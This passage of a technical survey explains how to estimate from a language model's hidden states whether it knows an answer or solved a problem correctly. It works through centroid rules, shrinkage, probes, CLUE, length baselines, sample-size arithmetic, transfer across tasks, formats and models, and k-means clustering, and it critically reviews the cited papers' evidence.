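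If the known question at (2, 1) becomes a music question and the unknown question at (−1, 4) becomes a geography question, the average topic coordinate is 2 in the known group and 4 in the unknown group. The plain score of the new music question is 12 − 18 = −6, so it still counts as unknown. Within the groups, the topic coordinate has a variance of 12, the other two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated. Dividing each squared difference by its coordinate's variance gives a score of 8.33 − 3.33 = 5, so the question counts as known again.

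The difficulty is estimating Σ. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Twenty reference questions in two groups can show variation in at most 18 directions. In the remaining 2,030 directions or more, the estimated variance is zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero. Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate with a simpler one:

Σ(λ) = (1 − λ) Σ + λ v I

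where v is the average variance over all coordinates, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the method is the nearest-centroid rule again. The fewer the examples, the closer λ should be to 1, so for a handful of questions the adjustment changes little unless the covariance comes from a larger set.

Shrinkage can't correct for a reference set in which topic and label coincide completely. In the first version of the topic example, the topic never varies within a group, so the adjustment gives it extra weight, as if it were an unusually reliable sign of knowledge. With λ = 0.5, the topic outweighs the other two coordinates 15 to 1 for the new question, compared with 6 to 1 under the plain rule.

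### Nearest neighbours and linear probes

Another option is to give the new question the majority label among its few closest references. For the new question at (2, 2), the squared distances are 1, 1 and 8 to the known references and 5, 10 and 13 to the unknown ones. Two of its three nearest neighbours are known, so it is again labelled known. With the original topic coordinate, all three nearest neighbours would be unknown.

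Nearest neighbours can work when a group has several separate clusters, for example if known geography questions and known music questions lie in different places. An average of the two clusters could fall in an empty region between them. However, nearest neighbours is more sensitive to labelling errors, because one mislabelled question can determine the result for every new question near it, whereas averaging dilutes the error.

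A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, but it searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples, whereas the centroid rule calculates them directly from the group averages. With thousands of examples, this search can find a better direction because it can learn to ignore irrelevant variation. With twenty examples and 2,048 coordinates, it will almost always find a perfect separation, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A penalty on large weights reduces this overfitting but adds a setting to tune.

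This also affects the centroid rule, because each reference question is included in its own group's average and pulls the centroid towards itself. With ten random vectors in each group and 2,048 independent coordinates, the rule would label practically all twenty correctly. Anyone scoring the reference questions should therefore leave each one out of its group's centroid before scoring it.

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tests the centroid rule on a different problem, in which a model classifies a new text after seeing a few labelled ones in the prompt, such as restaurant reviews marked "positive" or "negative". The usual method is to choose the label word to which the model gives the highest probability. The paper's method, Hidden Calibration, instead takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and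 assigns the label of the nearest centroid.

With 16 examples per class, Hidden Calibration did better than every alternative on average over ten datasets, for all six models tested. It improved on the strongest alternative by about 20%. A control that applied the same centroid rule to the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary did worse, so the advantage came at least partly from using the hidden states.

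Cho and colleagues chose centroids because they wanted the simplest possible classifier, so that any success would reflect the hidden states themselves. They argue that the method needs fewer examples than a linear probe and no gradient-based training, but their main comparison doesn't include a probe. It does include a nearest-neighbour method, but that method uses vocabulary probabilities instead of hidden states. The comparison therefore doesn't show which classifier works best on the same hidden states.

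The experiments also show why the distance between centroids is a poor measure by itself. As Cho and colleagues added more labelled texts to the prompt, the centroids often moved closer together, but the spread within each class shrank faster, so the classes became easier to separate. Separability depends on the ratio between this distance and the spread, as in the formula for δ. We should not expect similar results for knowledge, because the labelled texts show the model which distinction to make and so tighten the clusters. An ordinary factual question doesn't prompt the model to separate "known" from "unknown".

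### What the score assumes

The score can estimate knowledge only if the hidden states for known and unknown questions occupy different regions at the chosen layer, and other variation doesn't obscure that difference. New questions also have to resemble the labelled ones, and the labels have to reflect whether the model knows the answer.

A model can fail on a question for several reasons, such as an obscure name or confusing wording, and these need not produce similar hidden states. For example, known questions might lie around 0 on one coordinate, while unknown ones lie around −3 or +3. Both centroids would then be at 0, so distance to the centroids could not separate the two groups, but a nearest-neighbour method still could.

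Other variation can spread each group out along the line between the centroids, which makes δ small, or it can tilt that line, as the topic coordinate did. With few references, chance differences between the groups also tilt the line.

The rule classifies any vector, even one unlike any of the references. The question at (100, 100) received the same score as one in the middle of the references, and the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia questions was no better than chance on arithmetic. A simple safeguard is to record the distance to the closer centroid as well as the score, and to leave the question unclassified if that distance is much larger than it is for the references. This would catch the question at (100, 100), but a question can also lie close to the references and still differ from them in how its hidden state reflects whether the model knows the answer.

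The arithmetic is equally indifferent to what the labels mean. With labels based on semantic entropy, for example, the score estimates consistency, not correctness.

### CLUE: the same rule for finished solutions

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the nearest-centroid rule on a much larger scale. It needs the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, so it judges whether a finished solution is correct rather than predicting whether the model knows the answer.

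The models in the study write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. CLUE takes the hidden states at both markers in every layer and subtracts the earlier ones from the later ones:

Δ = h(end) − h(start)

Each difference has one vector per layer. CLUE averages the differences for correct solutions to get a success centroid, and those for incorrect solutions to get a failure centroid. To judge a new solution, it calculates the unsquared distance to each centroid in every layer, averages over the layers, and picks the closer centroid. Because the distances are not squared, the score is no longer exactly linear.

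CLUE subtracts the state at the opening marker, which is meant to remove the prompt's influence and leave the change due to reasoning. That state is essentially the question-end state, so CLUE subtracts the vector that an advance estimate would use.

To build the centroids, Liang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem for AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and for the harder part of MATH. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, and MATH is a collection of competition problems. A program checked the final answers, and they randomly picked 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions for each model. The models were Nemotron-1.5B, Polaris-4B and DeepSeek-8B, whose names give their size in billions of weights. The researchers tested on 64 new solutions per problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

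The paper compares CLUE's verdicts with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge. On the AIME solutions from Nemotron, CLUE was right 81% and 85% of the time, while GPT-4o never exceeded 60%. The table adds a simpler baseline, a judge that ignores the solution and always gives the more common verdict. Its accuracy is calculated from each model's average accuracy on AIME and from the class counts on WebInstruct, a set of questions from subjects such as physics, law and finance.

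| Model and test | CLUE's accuracy | Always the commoner verdict | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 80.9% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 87.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 85.2% | 65.0% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 77.7% | 75.4% | 80.7% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, WebInstruct | 60.4% | 68.4% | not reported | not reported |
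| Polaris-4B, WebInstruct | 59.2% | 56.1% | not reported | not reported |

On AIME, CLUE beats the baseline by a wide margin for Nemotron but by only about two points for Polaris, although its accuracy on AIME 2024 is about 81% for both. On WebInstruct, the classes for Nemotron contain 1,263 and 2,737 solutions, so always giving the more common verdict would beat CLUE by eight points. The WebInstruct results are therefore weaker evidence that hidden states encode correctness outside mathematics than Liang and colleagues claim, especially as they built new centroids from 5,000 WebInstruct training questions instead of reusing the mathematical ones.

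CLUE can fall below this baseline even if the hidden states contain information about correctness, because its cut-off treats correct and incorrect solutions as equally common. Moving the cut-off to suit the actual base rate might raise its accuracy. The last two columns are more informative because they don't depend on the base rate. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 100% in one and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%. CLUE averages 80% and 85% for Nemotron on AIME, and 70% and 75% for Polaris, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness in all four cases. However, GPT-4o did better than CLUE on the Polaris solutions to AIME 2024, averaging 74% when it saw only the final part of each solution.

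### Choosing among many solutions

CLUE can also rank several solutions to the same problem by their distance to the success centroid, ignoring the failure centroid. The final answer is then either the top solution's answer or the most common answer among the top 16. The usual alternative is a majority vote over all 64 solutions.

| Model | Test | One random solution | Majority of all 64 | CLUE's top solution | Majority of CLUE's top 16 |
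|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| | GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| | GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
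| | GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

The vote among CLUE's top 16 solutions was never less accurate than the full vote, but the gains on AIME came from only a few problems. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems, and the others are one or two. On GPQA, where the centroids still came from mathematics, CLUE's top solution for Polaris was right less often than a random one. DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the model's confidence, did about as well as CLUE on DeepSeek-8B, but CLUE was clearly better on the smaller models.

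Ranking solutions to the same problem rules out one alternative explanation, that the method only detects hard problems. Wrong solutions come disproportionately from hard problems, so such a method could do well at judging solutions pooled from many problems, but it could not pick the right solution from 64 attempts at one problem.

Liang and colleagues also tried two models trained mainly to imitate good solutions, Deepseek-7B and Qwen3-4B. CLUE barely helped these models rank their own solutions. Nemotron and Polaris, which were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, ranked those same solutions better. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model needs feedback on failures before it represents them distinctly. That is plausible, but each reported improvement is again 3.3 points, or one problem.

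Liang, Li and colleagues found that the distance between the success and failure centroids grows with depth, usually peaking in the final layers, and took this to mean that the correctness signal is stronger there. But hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude as each layer adds to them, which would increase the distance even if the groups overlapped just as much. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would show whether the groups become better separated. The version published in July 2026, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is more cautious. Its summary describes "measurable geometric differences" and limits the method to tasks where success can be checked reliably.

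### Could CLUE be measuring length?

The experiments with CLUE limited reasoning to 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, but they did not include a baseline that used length alone. This is a serious gap, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models attempted each problem ten times. On problems with both correct and incorrect answers, the incorrect ones were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

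CLUE subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from one that may be thousands of tokens later. If the later state reflects how much text came before it, the difference will too. The centroids would then differ partly because failures are longer on average than successes.

Length alone can predict correctness well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 for length across eight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Under the equal-Gaussian model, CLUE's rates of accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones on AIME would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.93. A length baseline could therefore plausibly match CLUE, though the comparison is rough because the models and problems differ.

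Choosing among solutions by length would also give some of the benefit. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 solutions per problem with each of four large reasoning models and picked the one with the shortest reasoning. Compared with a random choice, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 for three of the models, from 58.8% to 76.7%, from 71.8% to 80.0% and from 82.0% to 86.7%. The fourth model's accuracy fell slightly from 83.8%. The corresponding gains from taking CLUE's top solution were 22, 4 and 3 points.

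Problem difficulty may explain part of the link between length and correctness, but Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the link remained after they adjusted for difficulty. They proposed length as a standard baseline and concluded that it becomes useful only after a model has been trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* disputes this conclusion, since length worked equally well for models without such training and best of all for one of them, Gemma-3-27B. Both results support including length as a baseline for a reasoning model.

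A token limit can artificially strengthen the link, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering is marked wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin found that 60.6% of a small model's answers to arithmetic problems were marked correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct.

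To control for length, one can score the same solutions by length alone, compare only solutions of similar length, as *U-Space* does, or use regression to remove the linear effect of length from the hidden states. Kirin tested whether hidden states improved on a baseline of length and the probabilities of the generated tokens. On 680 synthetic logic problems, they raised the AUROC by 0.111. On 599 new problems, with the prompt's length and the number of proof steps added to the baseline, the increase was only 0.032 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.098). Even the larger increase may not show that hidden states can predict success. In an audit of 510 of the 680 problems, 56% of the readable answers had already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe used.

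## How many labelled examples are needed and how far they carry

The formulas for the nearest-centroid rule assume that the two centroids are known exactly. A reference set of twenty or fifty questions gives only estimates of them, and the errors in these estimates lower accuracy. Part of this loss in accuracy follows from simple geometry.

### What a small sample costs

We measure distance in units of the spread within each group, so the true centroids are δ = d/s apart, where d is their raw separation and s is the raw spread. Suppose each group has n questions whose hidden states vary equally in r independent directions.

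Averaging n questions leaves an error with variance 1/n in each direction. The difference between the two estimated centroids contains both errors, so its variance is 2/n per direction, and over r directions the squared length of the error is about 2r/n. When r is large, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true line between the centroids. By Pythagoras, the estimated line has a squared length of about δ² + 2r/n, and the angle θ between it and the true line satisfies

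cos θ ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2r/n)

Along the tilted line, the groups are only δ · cos θ apart, while their spread is still 1. With the cut-off at the true midpoint, the share of correct labels is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( (δ/2) · δ / √(δ² + 2r/n) )

For δ = 2, no number of examples can raise accuracy above Φ(1), or 84%. The formula gives:

| Questions per group | r = 10 | r = 50 | r = 500 | r = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
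| 5 | 76% | 66% | 56% | 52% |
| 25 | 82% | 76% | 62% | 54% |
| 100 | 84% | 81% | 70% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 84% | 81% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 82% |

With fifty labelled questions in total, the rule is barely more accurate than a coin toss if the hidden states vary equally in all 4,096 directions, but it is 76% accurate if they vary in only 50 directions. CLUE has 10,000 solutions in each group, so it would lose little accuracy in either case.

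A separation of 2 is optimistic. A trained probe at the end of trivia questions has an AUROC of 0.76, which corresponds to δ = 1. At that separation, 25 questions per group and r = 50 give an accuracy of 59%, compared with a maximum of 69%.

The formula also assumes groups of equal size. An average of fewer questions lies farther from the true centroid, and therefore farther from new questions of both kinds. If n₁ is the number of known references and n₂ the number of unknown ones, this adds r(1/n₂ − 1/n₁) to every score. With 30 known and 20 unknown references, δ = 2 and r = 4,096, the rule would label about 97% of new questions known, almost regardless of whether the model knew the answers. The bias is small with r = 50, and using equal groups removes it.

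### What it means when a small set works

Real hidden states don't vary equally in all directions. A common measure of effective dimension uses the variances λᵢ along the principal components:

r = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If one of ten directions has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the variances sum to 18 and their squares sum to 90, so the effective dimension r is 18²/90, or 3.6. Hidden states with thousands of coordinates can also have a much smaller effective dimension.

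If a set of fifty questions gives 76% accuracy, the effective dimension r could be about 50 with the groups 2 standard deviations apart, or r could be 4,096 with the groups 5.2 standard deviations apart. Labelling more questions would help distinguish these explanations. With 100 questions per group, accuracy should be about 81% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. Groups as far apart as in the second explanation probably differ in something cruder than knowledge, such as topic or answer format, which can be detected from a handful of examples.

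Some evidence suggests that the effective dimension is low. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to detect wrong answers from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b-it, which have 2,304 coordinates. They then repeated the training using only the leading directions of the training data. With 64 directions, the networks kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia collection used for training, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. With 16 directions, they kept 72% on TriviaQA but were no longer significantly better than chance on PopQA.

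A few dozen directions may therefore be enough for questions like the references, but not for more distant ones. Finding the leading directions from a large pool of unlabelled questions and measuring distances only along those reduces r without any extra labels, but it can discard information needed for the estimate on unusual questions. For trained probes, *Grounding Probes* (2026) compared cutting dimensions with tuning the penalty on large weights and found the two to be substitutes. Once the penalty was tuned, keeping all the dimensions worked slightly better for all but the smallest model.

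More labelled examples bring the centroid rule closer to its performance limit, at a rate the formula describes, but another classifier may have a higher limit. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training examples per model, so sampling error was negligible. On TriviaQA, the plain difference between group averages still reached a validation AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66. Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for variation within the groups, reached 0.66 to 0.77, and the neural networks reached 0.76 to 0.81. The task was unusually hard for an average, because the probes had to judge whether the word "True" or "False" after an answer was appropriate.

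### Fifty questions for scoring answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a fifty-question calibration in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged a direction from fifty labelled questions and used it to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, choosing by this direction gave the correct answer more often than choosing by the model's own probabilities. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

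How much these gains mean depends on the answer format. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. In cloze scoring, the tester appends each option to the question separately, without showing the others, and compares the probabilities the model gives them. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their baseline and did not test lettered scoring, which lets the model compare the options and might have produced better answers.

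The researchers conclude that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses, so the direction should be compared with the output scoring method that performs best, even if cloze scoring is arguably the closer match because it also scores each option without the others. The direction also benefits from fifty labelled questions, whereas neither scoring method needs any.

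The method itself is simple. For question Qᵢ, let h(Qᵢ, A) be the hidden state at the last token of the question followed by answer A, scaled to length 1. The contrastive difference is

dᵢ = h(Qᵢ, correct answer) − average of h(Qᵢ, w) over the wrong answers w

The direction is the average of dᵢ over fifty questions, again scaled to length 1. The score of a new answer is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, and the method picks the highest-scoring option.

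Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers is essential. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the hidden state for an empty answer, the direction captured what any answer, right or wrong, adds to a question. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

| Model | Cloze scoring | Minus the empty answer | Minus the wrong answers |
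|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0% | not reported | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | not reported | 59.0% |

Calibrating on fifty TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy on that benchmark from 29–40% to 72–81%. The gain is probably this large because the benchmark's wrong answers are common misconceptions, to which the model assigns high probability. But the direction may also reflect how the benchmark's writers phrase true answers. Scoring the answers without their questions would test this.

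The researchers also used the direction to detect whether individual answers were wrong. On 1,999 question-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for a log-probability score. The log-probability score is the cloze baseline again, so the gap is weak evidence of how the direction would compare with the model's best output. An AUROC of 0.693 corresponds to a separation of about 0.7 standard deviations between correct and incorrect answers, so the two groups overlap a lot.

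*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) ran a stricter test by adding hidden states to a detector that already used the model's output. The detector improved slightly. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the baseline was already close to perfect, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.

### Are fifty questions enough?

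Armstrong and colleagues concluded that accuracy stops improving at about fifty questions. Doubling the number to 100 left Qwen2.5-1.5B at 60.6% and lowered Gemma-2-2B from 67.8% to 65.6%. With 500 test questions, these results can't rule out a gain of a few points. Llama-3.2-1B went from 53.2% to 54.0%, but at the layer used, the highest-scoring option was correct 53.2% of the time and the lowest-scoring option 54.0% of the time. Those shares can't add up to more than 100% unless options tie, so something probably went wrong at that layer.

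They also trained a logistic regression probe on the same fifty questions. Its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the direction's on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA for every model, which they took to mean that the average captures all the information fifty examples can provide. They may be right, but neither method can learn much about variation within the groups from two hundred hidden states with thousands of coordinates each. Bhandari and colleagues found their large gaps with hundreds of thousands of examples.

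Fifty questions are also more useful here than in a reference set of known and unknown questions, because each comes with both correct and wrong answers. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what the question itself contributes, including its topic. A question in a reference set has only one label, so its topic stays in the average. The better precedent for a small set without such pairs is *Revealing economic facts* (2025), in which a linear model of hidden states estimated economic statistics after training on a few dozen labelled samples. Its estimates were often more accurate than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics.

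### Transfer to other tasks

A reference set that is large enough for one kind of question can be useless for another. Armstrong and colleagues applied the direction from ARC-Challenge to other benchmarks and measured the change from cloze scoring in percentage points.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | +5.0 | +20.4 | +19.7 |
| World history | +6.8 | +13.5 | +22.4 |
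| Chemistry | −4.4 | +4.9 | +8.4 |
| Physics | −4.0 | +5.3 | −4.6 |
| HellaSwag | −26.7 | −11.0 | −16.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +8.6 | +4.8 | +12.9 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +44.9 | +41.5 | +38.1 |

The choice of baseline may inflate all of these figures, so the differences between rows are more informative than the gains themselves. The direction transferred well to history, which shares little with school science except the form of the questions, but less well to physics. It hurt results on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Even fifty labelled HellaSwag questions helped only Qwen, by about 6 points.

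The researchers explain this pattern by the angles between directions. Across the five models, the cosines between the directions for ARC-Challenge, biology and TruthfulQA never exceeded 0.31, and in three models they were all below about 0.16 in absolute value. They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces.

Sampling error alone would produce some of the low similarity between directions from different tasks. The reported signal-to-noise ratio divides the length of the average difference by the typical spread of a single coordinate. It was about 11 for Llama-3.1-8B, but fifty unrelated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would give √(4,096/50), or about 9. By the same arithmetic, two directions for this model from separate sets of fifty ARC-Challenge questions would have a cosine of only about 0.35. The highest cosine observed between tasks,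 0.10, is still lower, but it should be compared with 0.35 rather than 1. The biology direction is probably noisier still, because it came from at most a few dozen questions. On biology questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.7% with the science direction and 40.3% with the biology direction.

But larger samples lead to a similar conclusion. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on several tasks and tested them on one left out, and performance dropped substantially. The hidden states formed a separate cluster for each task, and differed less between correct and incorrect answers than between tasks. Orgad and colleagues had also found that error detectors generalize to tasks requiring similar skills, but not to all tasks.

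In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined how different a task has to be before a learned direction stops working. They used true and false statements instead of questions, some about which cities are in which countries and others about arithmetic. Directions learned from statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked for negated statements and for pairs of facts, at least in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions failed when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country. A probe trained on two-city lists reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Matching references by topic would not have prevented this, because the topic and the required facts were the same. In arithmetic, directions learned from single operations did much worse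 on expressions with two or three operations.

Some probes transfer poorly because of how their training examples are labelled. Bhandari and colleagues suspected that ordinary correctness labels let a probe rely on cues such as answer length. To prevent this, they added "True" or "False" to each answer and balanced the four combinations of word and answer correctness, so that the answer alone could not predict whether the word was right. On Gemma-2-2b-it, a conventional probe's score fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, while the balanced version's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The balanced version transferred better in five of six tests. The two probes also took their input from different tokens, which may account for part of the difference.

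### Transfer to other answer formats

Armstrong and colleagues also tried their science direction on free-form answers. The model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the researchers used the direction to choose one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's greedy answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. The researchers blame the format, since the calibration answers were short phrases and the new ones were often whole sentences. That is plausible, but the wrong answers in ARC-Challenge were also written by people, whereas the model wrote the ones in this test. The model's own wrong answers are probably harder to distinguish from correct ones. Calibrating on free-form answers would help to separate the two explanations.

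*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also cites answer format and type of error as reasons why probes trained on two question sets did not transfer reliably to a third. But a shared format or task name does not guarantee good transfer. *Grounding Probes* trained probes on question answering, summarization and other tasks from one collection. On a second collection, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summarization.

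Research on routing, or choosing which model should answer a prompt, shows how strongly hidden states reflect answer format. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) used two collections of prompts with recorded results and costs for 11 and 13 models. They held out one source of prompts at a time, such as all the school arithmetic, and for each held-out prompt looked up the 100 nearest prompts from the other sources. The router then picked the model with the best record on those neighbours, after subtracting a penalty for cost.

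Nearness was measured both with a text embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and with the hidden state at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the RouterBench collection, 76.4% of the neighbours by text embedding had the same answer format as the new prompt (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with 99.9% by hidden state. In the SPROUT collection, the shares were 58.9% by text embedding and 90.2% by hidden state.

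| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Neighbours by text embedding, same format only | 0.697 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by hidden state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

The figures are average scores after subtracting the cost penalty. Restricting the text embedding to neighbours with the same format recovered most of the hidden states' advantage on RouterBench, but much less on SPROUT. Something besides format therefore contributes to the advantage, but Torti and colleagues could not identify it.

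This is only modest evidence that hidden states reveal what a model knows. When cost didn't count, no router beat the best single model on new sources. On RouterBench, most of the gain came from better estimates of cost, not of success. The hidden states also came from a model that was not among the candidates, so they could describe the prompt but not how the candidates processed it. In a reference set, format can largely determine which references are nearest. If most known questions are multiple-choice and most unknown ones are free-form, the centroid rule may label new questions by format.

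### When to collect new references

A new task type needs new reference examples, and so does a new answer format, even when the topic stays the same. If an application mixes several task types, keeping a balanced set of examples for each is safer than averaging them all into two centroids, because hidden states can differ more between tasks than between known and unknown questions.

A new prompt template can also require new labelled examples. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the instruction "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost orthogonal. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so adding or removing an instruction seems to matter more than rephrasing it. Changes in style may also be harmless. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register,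 Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a new collection of questions caused failures.

Using the method on a new model always requires hidden states from that model, because the coordinates of one model's hidden states have no fixed meaning in another's. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed at chance, even though the two models' hidden states have the same number of coordinates. Transfer worked much better when they described each example by its angles to a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, which they ran through each model. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be applied to another's. For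 predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the target model.

The anchors need no labels, but the mathematics probes needed 2,000 labelled examples from the original model and can fail without warning when transferred to another. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.52, while a probe trained on that model's own hidden states scored 0.79. The comparison by Ashuach and colleagues showed that labels don't transfer reliably either. Relabelling fifty questions with eight samples each takes 400 short answers, which is usually less work than finding out later that the old references no longer apply.

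## Clustering unlabelled questions and naming the clusters

Labelling a question requires several sampled answers and a grader, but computing its question-end hidden state takes only one pass through the model. One can therefore cluster the hidden states of thousands of unlabelled questions first, then use a few labels to decide which clusters should be named "known". This locates the cluster centres more precisely than a small labelled reference set could.

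### How k-means works

The usual method, k-means, divides a set of vectors into k clusters:

1. Choose k, and take k of the vectors at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres:

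J = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here c(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains hᵢ. The procedure always stops, but sometimes at a poor division, so people usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state reflects knowledge and the second reflects topic. A known and an unknown geography question are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a known and an unknown music question are at (1, 6) and (−1, 6). If k-means starts from two questions on the same topic, it stops with centres at (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which separate known from unknown questions perfectly and give J = 36. If it starts from two questions on different topics, it stops with centres at (0, 0) and (0, 6), which give J = 4. Choosing the run with the lowest J therefore selects the division by topic instead of the division by knowledge.

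The number of clusters, k, also has to be chosen. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) describes a typical method, applied to vectors for generated solutions. It scales the vectors to length 1, compresses them to 20 dimensions, rescales them, and runs k-means from ten starting points for each k from 5 to 12. It keeps the k with the best silhouette score, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This finds the most clearly separated clusters, whatever they represent, which in that study was the approach taken to a problem.

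### Naming the clusters

The majority-label rule gives each cluster the most common label among its labelled questions. A new question then gets the label of the cluster with the nearest centre. With two clusters, this is the centroid rule, except that the centres come from unlabelled data.

Purity is the share of labelled questions whose label matches their cluster's name. Here is an example with 100 labelled questions:

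| Cluster | Known | Unknown | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | Known |
| B | 9 | 21 | Unknown |
| C | 25 | 21 | Known |

The purity is (18 + 21 + 25)/100, or 64%. However, 52 of the questions are known, so labelling every question as known would be right 52% of the time. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% if every question has its own cluster. It is therefore best to name the clusters with one set of labels and measure accuracy on another.

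A few labels are enough to name a cluster only if a large majority of its questions have the same label. If 75% of the questions in cluster A are known, a majority vote of five random labels will give the wrong name about 10% of the time. In cluster C, where 54% are known, the vote will be wrong 42% of the time, and neither "known" nor "unknown" would be a very useful name.

### The cluster assumption

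The method relies on the cluster assumption: questions in the same cluster mostly share a label, so the boundary between known and unknown questions should run through a region with few questions.

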